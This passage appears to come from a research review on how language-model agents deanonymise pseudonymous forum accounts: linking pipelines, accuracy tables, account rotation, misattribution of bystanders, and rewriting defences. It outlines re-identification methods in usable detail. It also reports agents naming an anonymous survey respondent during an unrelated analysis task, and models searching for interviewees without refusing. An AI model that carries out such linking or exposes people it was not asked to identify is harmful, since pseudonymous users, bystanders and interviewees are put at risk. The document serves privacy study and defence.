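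Du and colleagues also compared AutoProfiler with the method of Staab and colleagues on comments by 300 synthetic users, whose traits they knew for certain. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right with each method:

| Trait | Staab and colleagues, real Reddit users | Same method, synthetic users | AutoProfiler, synthetic users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 88% | 92% |
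| Relationship status | 92% | 79% | 90% |
| Location | 86% | 80% | 88% |
| Age | 78% | 69% | 81% |
| Occupation | 72% | 74% | 95% |
| Education | 68% | 73% | 81% |
| Income | 63% | 67% | 76% |

To see how far a list of traits could go toward identifying someone, Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable and entered their traits into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five people for each user. For one user, a search by location, occupation, education and sex left only one person, whose age and language also fitted the profile, although neither had been used in the search.

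Filtering is a fragile way to search, because one wrong trait removes the right person. Going by the real Reddit users in the table, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance that GPT-4 gets location, sex, age and occupation all right is

0.86 × 0.98 × 0.78 × 0.72 ≈ 0.47

A searcher who required all four clues to match would therefore miss the target more than half the time. Weighing the clues together and tolerating a mismatch, as a human investigator would, is safer.

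### An agent with a search engine

Lermen and colleagues first tried the simplest method: they described a person to an AI agent with web search and asked who it was. They tested this on 338 Hacker News users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that directly identified the user, and the agent then tried to work out the user's name.

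The agent had no fixed pool of candidates, so it had to find them on the open web. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer in nearly all the others. About 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

This kind of test can't show how much of the success is due to the model rather than the search engine. It also gives only one combination of precision and recall, though a searcher might want to trade one for the other. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method from separate stages so they could measure what each adds.

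### Four stages

Suppose that a former colleague has Ines's LinkedIn page and wants to find her account among the many thousands on a forum. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Extract. A language model reads each account's posts and writes a short summary of the person behind them. For Ines's account it might be "works with animals, probably as a nurse; keeps bees; trained in another city; has a brother". Another summary covers what her LinkedIn page gives about her jobs and education.
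2. Search. A program turns every summary into an embedding and finds the accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn page. "Works at an animal clinic" and "veterinary nurse" end up close together even though they share no words. This step is cheap, and leaves a shortlist of perhaps 100 accounts.
3. Reason. A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest account, or none. A stronger model then examines that one pair more carefully. It might reject a beekeeping nurse who was still a student when Ines was already working, a contradiction that barely affects an embedding.
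4. Calibrate. The model gives its confidence in the match, and the searcher accepts only matches above a chosen threshold.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings used simpler versions of the last three steps. It didn't need an extraction step because the ratings were already in a table.

### 987 careers and 89,000 accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested the four stages on 987 LinkedIn pages whose owners had Hacker News accounts. Each page had a match in the candidate pool of about 89,000 active accounts.

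For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to careers. It describes each person by a list of up to 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and calculates

similarity = total weight of the attributes that both have / total weight of the attributes that either has

An attribute that c users share has a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so rare attributes count for more. If 20,000 users mention the programming language Python and 50 mention the city of Porto, Porto counts about two and a half times as much. The table gives recall at three levels of precision:

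| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The Netflix method identified one person in 987, or 0.1%, compared with 45.1% for the language model method. It relied on a fixed list of 332 attributes, and a remark like "I had to retrain the whole clinic when we changed booking systems" contains none of them. It is a weak baseline, and the researchers did not test a stylometric method or a human investigator on the same task. The results therefore show only how much language models improve on one older technique.

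Embedding search alone does moderately well at 90% precision but finds few people at 99%, because a close embedding isn't a reliable sign that a match is right. Adding a reasoning step to read the shortlist raises recall at 99% precision tenfold.

A couple more mistakes could change that last figure a good deal, because at 99% precision the best version found about 445 people and picked a wrong account about four times. In the runs that tested different pool sizes, recall at 99% precision was 33% with the full pool.

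Recall falls slowly as the pool grows. At 90% precision, the method with reasoning found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, while search alone dropped from 48% to 27%. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results with reasoning, where N is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extending this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but a pool of 100 million is over a thousand times larger than any tested.

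### Were the test accounts too easy?

As Ottenheimer objected, these Hacker News users weren't trying to hide, and removing their links to LinkedIn afterwards doesn't change how they had written for years.

In the clean-up, the researchers deleted web addresses, usernames and code repositories, and replaced the names of projects a user had founded with general descriptions. They kept universities, colleagues' names, local businesses, hobbies and technical skills, reasoning that searching for any one of these wouldn't lead directly to the user. But a person who wanted to hide might never have mentioned a colleague by name.

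In two smaller tests, the agent's success depended heavily on what people mentioned. It correctly named 13 of 25 Reddit users who posted on academic forums (52%), but only nine of 36 who had asked for comments on their CVs (25%), probably because many of them discussed software jobs without naming an employer or project. In the 250 profiles Du and colleagues studied, users who revealed more sensitive facts also tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. If that is common, people who share sensitive facts are harder to identify than the average user, and much harder than people who link to their LinkedIn profiles.

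Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high. But they reply that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated method should be no more likely to guess wrongly about an average profile than about a test profile. They conclude that when the method gives a name, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the reply. Suppose the agent makes the same number of wrong guesses, 25, about 338 careful users, but correctly identifies only 34 of them instead of 226. Its precision then drops from 90% to 58%. To keep its precision, it would also have to make fewer wrong guesses about people who reveal less. A good confidence score might reduce those wrong guesses, but a test on people who link to their own CVs can't show whether it does.

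Lermen and colleagues also point out that the method worked in several different settings. In some, they split one Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts, so they didn't need people who had named themselves. A reader of their online summary thought the closest thing to a proper test was their experiment on interviews someone else had already redacted.

### People who had not named themselves

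In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Interviewees from the general workforce were told that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". The 125 scientists among the participants had to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the result, and few people may have worked on each project.

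In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search the web for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent returned seven matches with high confidence, and Li accepted six after reading the interviews and publications. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the search to those people.

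Three other studies tried to identify people from the same interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which an agent found that an interviewee's description of their research philosophy was nearly identical to a passage on a public academic profile. Wen and Li (the same Li) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews, not only the scientists.

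| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 with scientists | 6 | Read interviews and publications |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 with scientists | 9 | By hand; rejected 2 more |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 6 | By hand, against public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Repeated the search |

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees, so none of these counts is certain. Wen and Li accepted a name only if at least three of four runs agreed on it, at least two of them with high confidence. Of the 72 interviews where their main method had pointed to a particular person, 42 passed, and a different method produced one more. This suggests a single confident answer is often unreliable. Agreement between runs doesn't prove a match either, since a model can make the same mistake four times.

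The rates are much lower than on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues identified nine scientists, which is 27% of the 33 interviews they attempted but only 7% of all 125, and Wen and Li matched 3.4% of the full collection. But the interviewees had provided far less text than a six-year posting history, and some were identified from a single conversation. Several interviewees had doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, so being named could hurt them.

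Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the consent but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

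Ko and colleagues also tried two kinds of text that people had not written for publication. They chose 40 search histories released by the internet company AOL in 2006, all with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, an agent proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. An agent identified only one person from 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could confirm that name because the conversations came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations contained too few clues to narrow the search to one person.

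### What the models may already remember

Language models learn from web text that probably includes Hacker News and Reddit, so a model might recognise a user from its training data instead of working out who they are. Lermen and colleagues respond that more reasoning effort improved the results, which memory alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn pages are probably not in the training data. They add that if memory does help, people on any site whose posts are in the training data are still exposed.

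The first answer is only partly convincing. Extra effort raised recall from 36% to 45% at 99% precision but made no real difference at 90% precision, and it might also help a model remember more. The interviews are better evidence that models can make a link without having memorized it, because there was no public list of interviewees for them to learn.

Memory clearly matters for people with a public presence. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, three models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching the web. The subjects were real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. A veterinary nurse like Ines is much less likely to appear in a model's training data, so someone looking for her would depend more on what they could find about her online now.

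### Linking that nobody asked for

In the experiments so far, the aim was to identify someone. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people while doing another task. For example, the manager of Ines's clinic might give an agent the staff rota, with names, and the results of an anonymous staff survey, and ask whether late shifts make people unhappy. To answer, the agent may match the two tables and report that the nurse who wants to resign is Ines.

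The researchers built 60 pairs of small tables like these. Each table described ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The tables shared five columns, two of which held unusual details that would give the person away. Agents received each pair three times with different requests. An ordinary request might be to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more. The others asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, or for a particular customer. The table shows how often the agent identified the person:

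| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

These figures show how readily an agent makes an obvious link and reports it. They don't predict how often an agent would identify someone in a large collection, because each table had only ten people and two columns made the match easy. Ko and colleagues had also chosen tasks that needed both tables, so the agents had to compare them to some extent, but they mostly didn't need to name the person. GPT-5 named the person in only 13% of the ordinary tasks, yet scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing them, not far below Claude 4.5's 0.97.

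## Does changing accounts still protect, and how often is the wrong person named?

When Ines abandons an account and opens another, she relies on nobody connecting the two. It is hard to test how often this works because people who rotate successfully don't tell researchers which accounts were theirs. Lermen and colleagues therefore simulated rotation by splitting single Reddit accounts in two.

### Two halves of one history

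The researchers chose users who had been active for at least three years and had written at least 200 comments. They cut each history at a point that left at least 100 comments on either side and discarded everything within six months of the cut, so the halves were a year apart and couldn't share remarks about the same news or house move. The earlier half represented an abandoned account and the later half its replacement. In the main test, the program had to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones, half of which came from other users.

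The program followed the same four stages as in the LinkedIn test, with some changes. A model first discarded comments that revealed nothing new about the writer. Its instructions gave a beekeeping forum as an example of a place where merely posting is informative. A second model then listed each user's most distinctive traits, with instructions to look for those that would still be true in a different year and skip temporary ones, such as looking for a job. Someone like Ines takes these lasting traits with her to a new account. For each earlier half, an embedding search picked out 15 later halves with similar lists, and a model chose the most likely match.

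The final stage put all the proposed matches in order of plausibility. A smaller model compared them two at a time, over 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, and the researchers accepted only the matches that ranked above a chosen point. The table shows recall at three levels of precision. Its first row is an adaptation of the Netflix method, which looks at the forums where each half posted:

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
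|---|---|---|---|
| Forums in common | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Search alone | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and choice | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, choice and ranking | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The full method linked two thirds of the users at 90% precision and over a third at 99%. It couldn't have linked many more, because the correct match was on the shortlist of 15 only about 80% of the time. The ranking stage compares proposed matches with one another, so it needs a large batch of them. A government or company linking accounts across a whole site would have such a batch. A former partner looking only for Ines couldn't use this stage, so his chance of finding her would be closer to 48%.

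Precision is also an average, and the weakest matches a searcher accepts are much less reliable. Relaxing the full method's threshold from 98% precision to 90% adds about 985 right matches and 325 wrong ones, so only about three in four of the added matches are right.

### How close this is to a real change of account

Lermen and colleagues point out that two halves of one account are naturally alike. The users weren't trying to make their later posts differ from their earlier ones, whereas someone who changes accounts for safety may also drop a hobby, leave a forum or stop mentioning her job. The 67% figure is probably too high for such a person.

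In other ways, the test was harder than a real search might be. Ines would normally start her new account within days of leaving the old one, while she was still complaining about the same roadworks. Reddit and Hacker News show when a user opened an account, so a searcher could begin with accounts opened just after hers went quiet. The program compared lists of traits and largely ignored writing style, which a searcher could also use. It's hard to know whether these advantages would outweigh a careful user's precautions.

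Ines would be harder to identify in a larger pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall at 90% precision would drop to about 35% among a million candidates. They extrapolated from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and warn that the margins of error are large. In this trend, recall falls by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in pool size, compared with nine in their LinkedIn test. Ines gets little of this protection if she returns to the same beekeeping forum, where perhaps a few hundred people are active, although keeping bees no longer sets her apart there.

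### What a searcher recovers from ten years

In the earlier example, Ines opened a new account every January for ten years and gave away her surname in the fifth. A searcher then followed links to her earlier and later accounts until one failed. If the recall figures at 90% precision are the chance of making each link, the expected results are:

| Searcher | Chance of each link | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
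| Links thousands of users at once, 10,000 candidates | 67% | 4.4 |
| Looks only for Ines, 10,000 candidates | 48% | 2.8 |
| Links thousands of users at once, a million candidates | 35% | 2.1 |

On these figures, rotation still hides more than half of her history from the strongest method.

That assumes each link succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. A veterinary nurse who keeps bees is easy to recognise every year, while somebody who mostly discusses popular television may never be. At the other extreme, suppose that 67% of users are linkable every time and the rest never are. The average exposure is then about seven years, because most people have all ten years exposed and the others only one. The real average is probably between these two estimates. Either way, rotation helps people with unusual lives the least.

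At 90% precision, the chance that five accepted links in a row are all right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 99% precision, the chance is 95%, but the searcher finds fewer links to follow. After a wrong link, the searcher is reading a stranger's posts and looking for that stranger's other accounts. Comparing accounts that aren't next to each other in the chain would catch some of these mistakes.

Some evidence also comes from actual account rotation. The Hacker News user who changes accounts every year or two found three old ones among the style tool's top four matches. That user knew which three were right, but a stranger would have had to guess. Another user in grep_it's thread, who had no other accounts, still got half a dozen matches of 85% or more.

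### Rotating early and rotating late

Everyone in the Reddit experiment had at least 100 comments on each side of the cut, so it can't show what happens to people who drop an account after a few posts. Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, measured how the number of comments affects linking by style. They had LUAR, the neural network that learns to recognise authors, search for 100 Reddit users among 68,000 candidates. LUAR put the right user in its top eight results 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16.

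The lower figure represents only two people. A much larger test, in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, at least roughly supports the upper one. When LUAR was used to find 25,000 authors among 111,396, it ranked the right author in its top eight 82% of the time.

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) uses Bao and Carpuat's result to argue that people should consider the privacy of a whole account, not of each post. A habit too faint to notice in one comment becomes clear when it recurs in many. Averaging a measurement over 16 comments cuts its random variation to about a quarter (1/√16) but leaves the effect of the writer's lasting habits unchanged.

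What people talk about adds up too. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the large forum as one account and the posts in the smaller forums as another. They kept only the film reviews, and tried to match the two accounts:

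| Films discussed on both accounts | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

People who mentioned at least five of the same films on both accounts made up 14% of the group but, at these rates, about 45% of those the method found at 90% precision. Matching depends on the overlap between the accounts, so someone could review 200 films on one and stay hidden if she never mentioned any of them on the other. The researchers left out people with no films in common because no method could match them on films alone.

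A simple model shows what this means for somebody deciding when to rotate. Suppose that there are ten lasting facts about Ines that help to distinguish her, and that each comment has a 0.5% chance of revealing any given one. After n comments, the chance that an account has revealed a particular fact is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. A fact helps a searcher to link two accounts only if it appears on both, so the expected number of shared facts is ten times the product of the two chances:

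| Comments on the old account | Comments on the new account | Shared facts expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 8.4 |

If one user in 20 shares each fact and the facts are independent, three facts narrow 10,000 accounts to about one. A user who changes accounts after 20 comments gives a searcher almost nothing to match, but she is always a newcomer, with the disadvantages that Friedman and Resnick describe.

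Someone who changes accounts late can't take back what her old account has revealed. Her new account is fairly safe in the first weeks but becomes easier to link to the old one as she posts, so it protects her less after a year. If she also drops half of her old subjects, the expected number of facts the two accounts share halves, which may protect her more than changing names again. But Ines probably uses the forum because of bees, so she may not want to drop that subject.

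### When most accounts have no match

In the main Reddit test, every earlier half had a later half to find. In practice, many people who abandon an account never open another one, and a program that looks for their new accounts can only be wrong or give no answer. With shorter symbols, the earlier formula for precision is

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is again the share of searches with a match in the pool, and T is the recall. M is how often the method picks a wrong account when the right one is in the pool, and F is how often it picks an account when the pool has no match.

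Suppose that T is 0.5, M is 0.02 and F is 0.01. The method finds half of the people who can be found, and seldom names anyone when it shouldn't. Here are the results of 10,000 searches:

| Searches with a match | Right | Wrong, with a match in the pool | Wrong, with no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |
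| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 100 | 5% |

The method is the same in every row. To get back to 90% precision when one search in 100 has a match, the method would have to cut F from 1% to about 0.04%, or one wrong guess for about every 2,800 accounts without a match.

A searcher's situation therefore matters as much as the method. Someone who knows that Ines always comes back to the forum is near the top of the table, while a site that compares each new account with its list of banned users may be near the bottom, because most new accounts belong to new people.

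Lermen and colleagues tested how well their method works when matches are rare by adding 5,000 earlier halves that had no later half in the pool. They left out the ranking stage, partly because its results would vary too much under these conditions. They report that recall at 90% precision stays at 9% or more even if only one search in 10,000 has a match, and suggest that the method could still find the few identifiable people.

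Their sample is too small to establish this. With 9% recall and one match in 10,000 searches, 90% precision requires F to be no more than about one in a million. If the program had made even one guess about the 5,000 unmatched halves, F would have been at least one in 5,000, and precision could not have exceeded a third even with perfect recall. At the strictest setting, it must have made none. That is a good result, but a program with a true F of 0.06% would also make no guesses about 5,000 unmatched halves roughly one time in 20, and its precision would be only about 1.5% when one search in 10,000 has a match. To be reasonably sure of 90% precision at this setting, a searcher would need a match in at least one search in 18.

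### What 90% precision doesn't mean

People sometimes misread 90% precision as meaning that a method wrongly identifies 10% of all users. In *RIP burner accounts*, a thread started by dangoodin, one reader converted the study's precision into a 10% false positive rate, applied it to a billion Facebook accounts, and concluded that the method would wrongly flag 100 million users.

Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, while the false positive rate, F, is the share of searches with nothing to find that still produce a name. Lermen and colleagues' agent named the wrong person for 25 of 338 Hacker News users, or 10% of its guesses and 7% of the users. F can't be calculated from this test, because every user in it had a LinkedIn page to find. In the table of 10,000 searches, F is 1% in every row, but precision ranges from 94% to 5%.

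Scale is still a good reason to worry. If a method wrongly matched 1% of accounts that had no true match, it would make ten million wrong matches across a billion such accounts.

### Who gets named by mistake

Some people are more likely than others to be wrongly named as the author. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied Reddit users who displayed their gender, year of birth or native language next to their usernames. They trained a conventional stylometric program on about 5,000 words by each user, then used it to pick the author of a given comment from 4, 8 or 16 candidates. With 16 candidates, it was right about 70% of the time.

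When the true author was among the suspects, the program's error rate did not differ significantly by gender, generation or native language, so belonging to a particular one of these groups gives a pseudonymous user no extra protection.

Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the suspects, which forced the program to choose somebody else. It tended to choose a person of the same gender, generation or language background as the author. The gender pattern was weaker with 16 suspects than with 4 or 8, and the generation pattern was inconsistent when there were only 4. The language pattern was stronger when the non-native speakers of English all had the same first language.

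The true author is also missing when someone has left a site for good. If an English-language forum bans a Portuguese speaker and he never returns, a program that searches the new accounts for him will tend to suspect other Portuguese speakers. Wyss and Overdorf didn't let their program abstain, so their test shows whom it wrongly names, but not how often a more cautious program would make such mistakes.

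The risk also varies between individuals. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* counts how often each author appears in the top ten results for texts by other people. With LUAR, 4,290 of the 111,396 Reddit authors appeared more than twice as often as they would if everyone ran the same risk, and 54 more than five times as often. The worst-affected author appeared almost ten times as often with LUAR, and 39 times as often with SBERT, a general-purpose embedding. An average author would appear only a few times, so chance alone would put some people above twice the equal-risk rate, but hardly anyone above five times.

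People whose embeddings lie close to the average of all authors tend to rank higher for texts they didn't write. Their writing is moderately similar to everybody's, so they often appear near the top of the list when the program finds no strong match. But they don't rank especially high for their own texts. With LUAR on Reddit, the authors who were hardest to find were closer to the average than authors picked at random. An ordinary style therefore gives Ines some protection from being found, but puts her at more risk of being named as the writer of someone else's texts.

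More accurate models aren't necessarily fairer. Of the five models tested on Reddit, LUAR was by far the most accurate, but the least accurate one spread the risk most evenly.

### What a wrong match costs

A wrong match can do harm before anyone treats it as proof. In a criminal investigation, just being on a list of possible authors can lead to unwelcome scrutiny, even if the police later lose interest. Forum moderators who mistake a newcomer for a banned user may close her account, and she has no posting history there to show that she is someone else.

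A wrong match may do more harm if the searcher then has an agent write a dossier on the person named, like the ones Paleka and colleagues produced. Most of the dossier could be accurate, because the job, address and relatives it lists would be the bystander's own. A reader who checked those details and found them correct might become more confident that the bystander also wrote the posts.

Bao and Carpuat warn that disguised writing can lead identification tools to name an unsuspecting person. They consider this a serious concern when the people using the tools don't know the writing has been disguised. The tools' record of accuracy on ordinary text would then make the accusation more believable.

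A bystander may find it hard to clear her name. If she has a pseudonymous account of her own, she could point to differences between its posts and those blamed on her, but that would reveal the account. If she has never had one, she would have to prove that an account isn't hers, and usually only the platform has the login records that could show this.

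## Can rewriting text or restraining models keep accounts apart?

Suppose Ines writes, "Our practice shuts early Wednesdays so that's when I do the school hives." A language model could turn this into "I look after the beehives at the school on Wednesdays, when the clinic closes early." The wording and punctuation are new, so there is less for a style-comparison program to match. But the sentence still reveals that she works at a clinic that closes early on Wednesdays and keeps bees at a school. If she deleted those facts instead, the remaining text might still sound like her. To keep two accounts apart, she would have to hide both her style and the facts, and most defences are designed to hide only one.

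### Disguising your own style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether untrained writers could hide their style by writing differently. They recruited 45 people online, who each supplied about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays and reports. Each person then described their neighbourhood in 500 words while trying to hide their style. They also read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day while imitating his style. The whole task took about an hour.

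With 40 candidates, the best of three programs correctly identified who wrote ordinary passages about 82% of the time. When participants disguised their style, its accuracy fell close to chance, and the other two programs did no better than guessing. When participants imitated McCarthy, some programs attributed the passages to him up to 67% of the time. Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and they had used shorter words and sentences.

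Machine translation into another language and back did much less. It typically lowered two programs' accuracy from about 65% to about 50%, and the third's from about 85% to 75%. It also garbled the text. A line by McCarthy about remembering what you put into your head began "You are dead" after translation through German and Japanese.

The 2012 experiment had no control group. The disguised passages were about a new subject, while the ordinary passages often shared subjects with the writing used to train the programs, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the change of subject. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the test with new volunteers and had some of them describe their neighbourhood undisguised. With ten candidates, a program identified 37% of these writers, 22% of those who imitated McCarthy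 and 14% of those who tried to hide their style. A random guess would be right 10% of the time. Disguise helped, but by less than the 2012 result suggested. Modern translation software did nearly as well as imitation, with 24% of writers identified after their text was translated into Japanese and back, although it sometimes kept misspellings such as "optomistic".

Ines would find it much harder to keep up a disguise for years than for 500 words. If she always disguised her writing with short, plain sentences, that habit would itself help link her disguised posts to one another.

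*Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) found that simply instructing a language model to "write differently" reduced the accuracy of authorship attribution to close to chance while keeping the text's meaning. Models with only 8 to 9 billion parameters did better than far larger commercial ones. Giving the model a persona or examples to follow often made the disguise worse. But the tests used single texts, while someone comparing accounts can read many posts at once.

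### Choosing the rewrites together

A rewriter that handles each post separately can't detect patterns that the rewritten posts share. It might remove nine tenths of Ines's habits from every post but leave the same tenth each time, and over many posts that tenth can still identify her. Ma and colleagues therefore choose the rewrites for a whole account together.

Their test treats each user as having two accounts with 16 posts each. For every post, the method works as follows:

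1. A model writes a short summary that keeps the main point and the mood.
2. A second model writes four new versions from the summary, so it never sees the original wording.
3. A program discards the two versions closest to the original in style.
4. The program chooses between the remaining two by looking at the whole account.

To make this choice, the program puts each version into the account in turn and uses LUAR to compute an embedding of all 16 posts. It then calculates

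L = α × P − (1 − α) × C

and prefers the version with the lower L. P is the similarity between this account and the user's other account. C is the average similarity between this account and the eight most similar accounts of other people. Both are cosine similarities, which are higher when two embeddings point in more nearly the same direction. The weight α is 0.6, so moving away from the user's other account counts for somewhat more than moving towards the crowd.

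Suppose that one version of Ines's post gives P = 0.70 and C = 0.80, and the other gives P = 0.65 and C = 0.60. The scores are

0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.10

0.6 × 0.65 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.15

The program chooses the first version, even though it leaves her two accounts more alike. A searcher ranks candidates against one another, so Ines is safer if several strangers look more like her than her second account does. If two versions score within 0.002 of each other, the program picks the one that shares fewer short sequences of characters with the other account.

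With two versions of each of 32 posts, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations for each user. The program goes through the posts once, choosing the best version of each while holding the others fixed, instead of trying every combination.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship, and on 250 bloggers. They compared it with two methods that rewrite each post separately. KiP, from Bao and Carpuat's *Keep It Private*, is a language model trained to hide style while staying fluent. JAMDEC extracts keywords, has a small model write many versions around them, and filters the results. The table shows how often LUAR put the right user in its top eight, which a random ranking would do 3.2% of the time:

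| Rewriting method | Reddit, 1 post | Reddit, 16 posts | Blogs, 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| KiP | 17.6% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| New method without joint choice | 14.5% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| New method with joint choice | 3.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |

With one post, the full method reduces LUAR's performance almost to chance. With 16 posts, KiP offers hardly any protection, while adding joint choice to the full method improves protection by 12 to 14 percentage points. But LUAR still ranks the right account in its top eight for three in five users, about 19 times the rate expected by chance, and a searcher can easily read eight accounts.

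Because the program uses LUAR to choose the rewrites, they might work only against LUAR. Ma and colleagues checked this with a simpler program that counts sequences of characters and words. On the 16-post Reddit accounts, the simpler program put the right user in its top eight 79% of the time without rewriting, 40% with JAMDEC and 22% with joint choice, so the protection isn't specific to LUAR.

In these tests, the program rewrote both accounts. If strangers have already copied Ines's old posts, she can only rewrite the new ones, and a searcher would compare them with the originals. The test closest to her situation used 500 journalists. The program rewrote either their tweets or their articles, and the attacker had the original text of the other. The right journalist was among the attacker's top eight candidates in 5% to 8% of cases, compared with 7% to 15% with the older methods. But linking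 tweets to articles is hard even without rewriting, and the comparison doesn't include unrewritten text.

The method also makes Ines's account look more like other people's, and Ma and colleagues warn that someone may then blame one of them for her posts. It doesn't hide facts either, because it is meant to keep the meaning. In one example, the rewritten posts still mentioned a parent's illness, a loss of faith and a problem with tuition fees, a combination that a former partner could recognise without stylometry.

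### One model attacks and another rewrites

Ordinary anonymisation software looks for names, addresses and other standard identifiers, and misses facts that a reader can infer. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. Either remark reveals the writer's approximate age, so removing only one does not hide it.

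Their method uses one language model to guess a writer's personal traits, such as age, location and occupation, and another to hide them. The first model explains which clues it used, and the second removes those clues or makes them vaguer. They repeat this on the new text until the first model can't infer anything or they reach a set number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the second changed subtler phrasing that still suggested it. Over three rounds, the accuracy of the guesses fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

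That attacker worked from the text alone, whereas a searcher today can give an agent access to the web. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested the method against such agents. They used 53 of the interviews Anthropic published, each of which an agent had already traced to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They rewrote each interview in several ways and had three commercial models search the web for the interviewee, and none of the models refused.

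The last column of the table shows how much useful detail survived. Li and colleagues paired facts about each interviewee with things the person had said, and measured the share of these pairs that a model could still recover:

| Treatment | Interviewees found, out of 53 | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
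| Attacker and rewriter, as in Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions also specified what the model should preserve, which may explain why they protected people less well than the brief ones. Replacing words at random hid everyone but made the text useless to readers.

Staab and colleagues' attacker looks for eight standard traits, which don't include details like an unusual research project or the hives behind a school. Li and colleagues' own method, AURA, first has an agent search the web to learn which details could identify this particular person, and adds them to the eight traits. It then runs the attacker and rewriter to locate the risky passages. It writes several replacements for only those passages and selects a version mainly by how little it reveals.

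When AURA was limited to the eight standard traits and used the same model as the older method, agents found about 11 people on average with either method, but AURA kept more detail. So its better protection comes mostly from looking for the right facts. Even the best result, in which agents found none of 53 people, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The tests also used single interviews, whereas someone with a six-year account would have to check each new post against everything she had already revealed.

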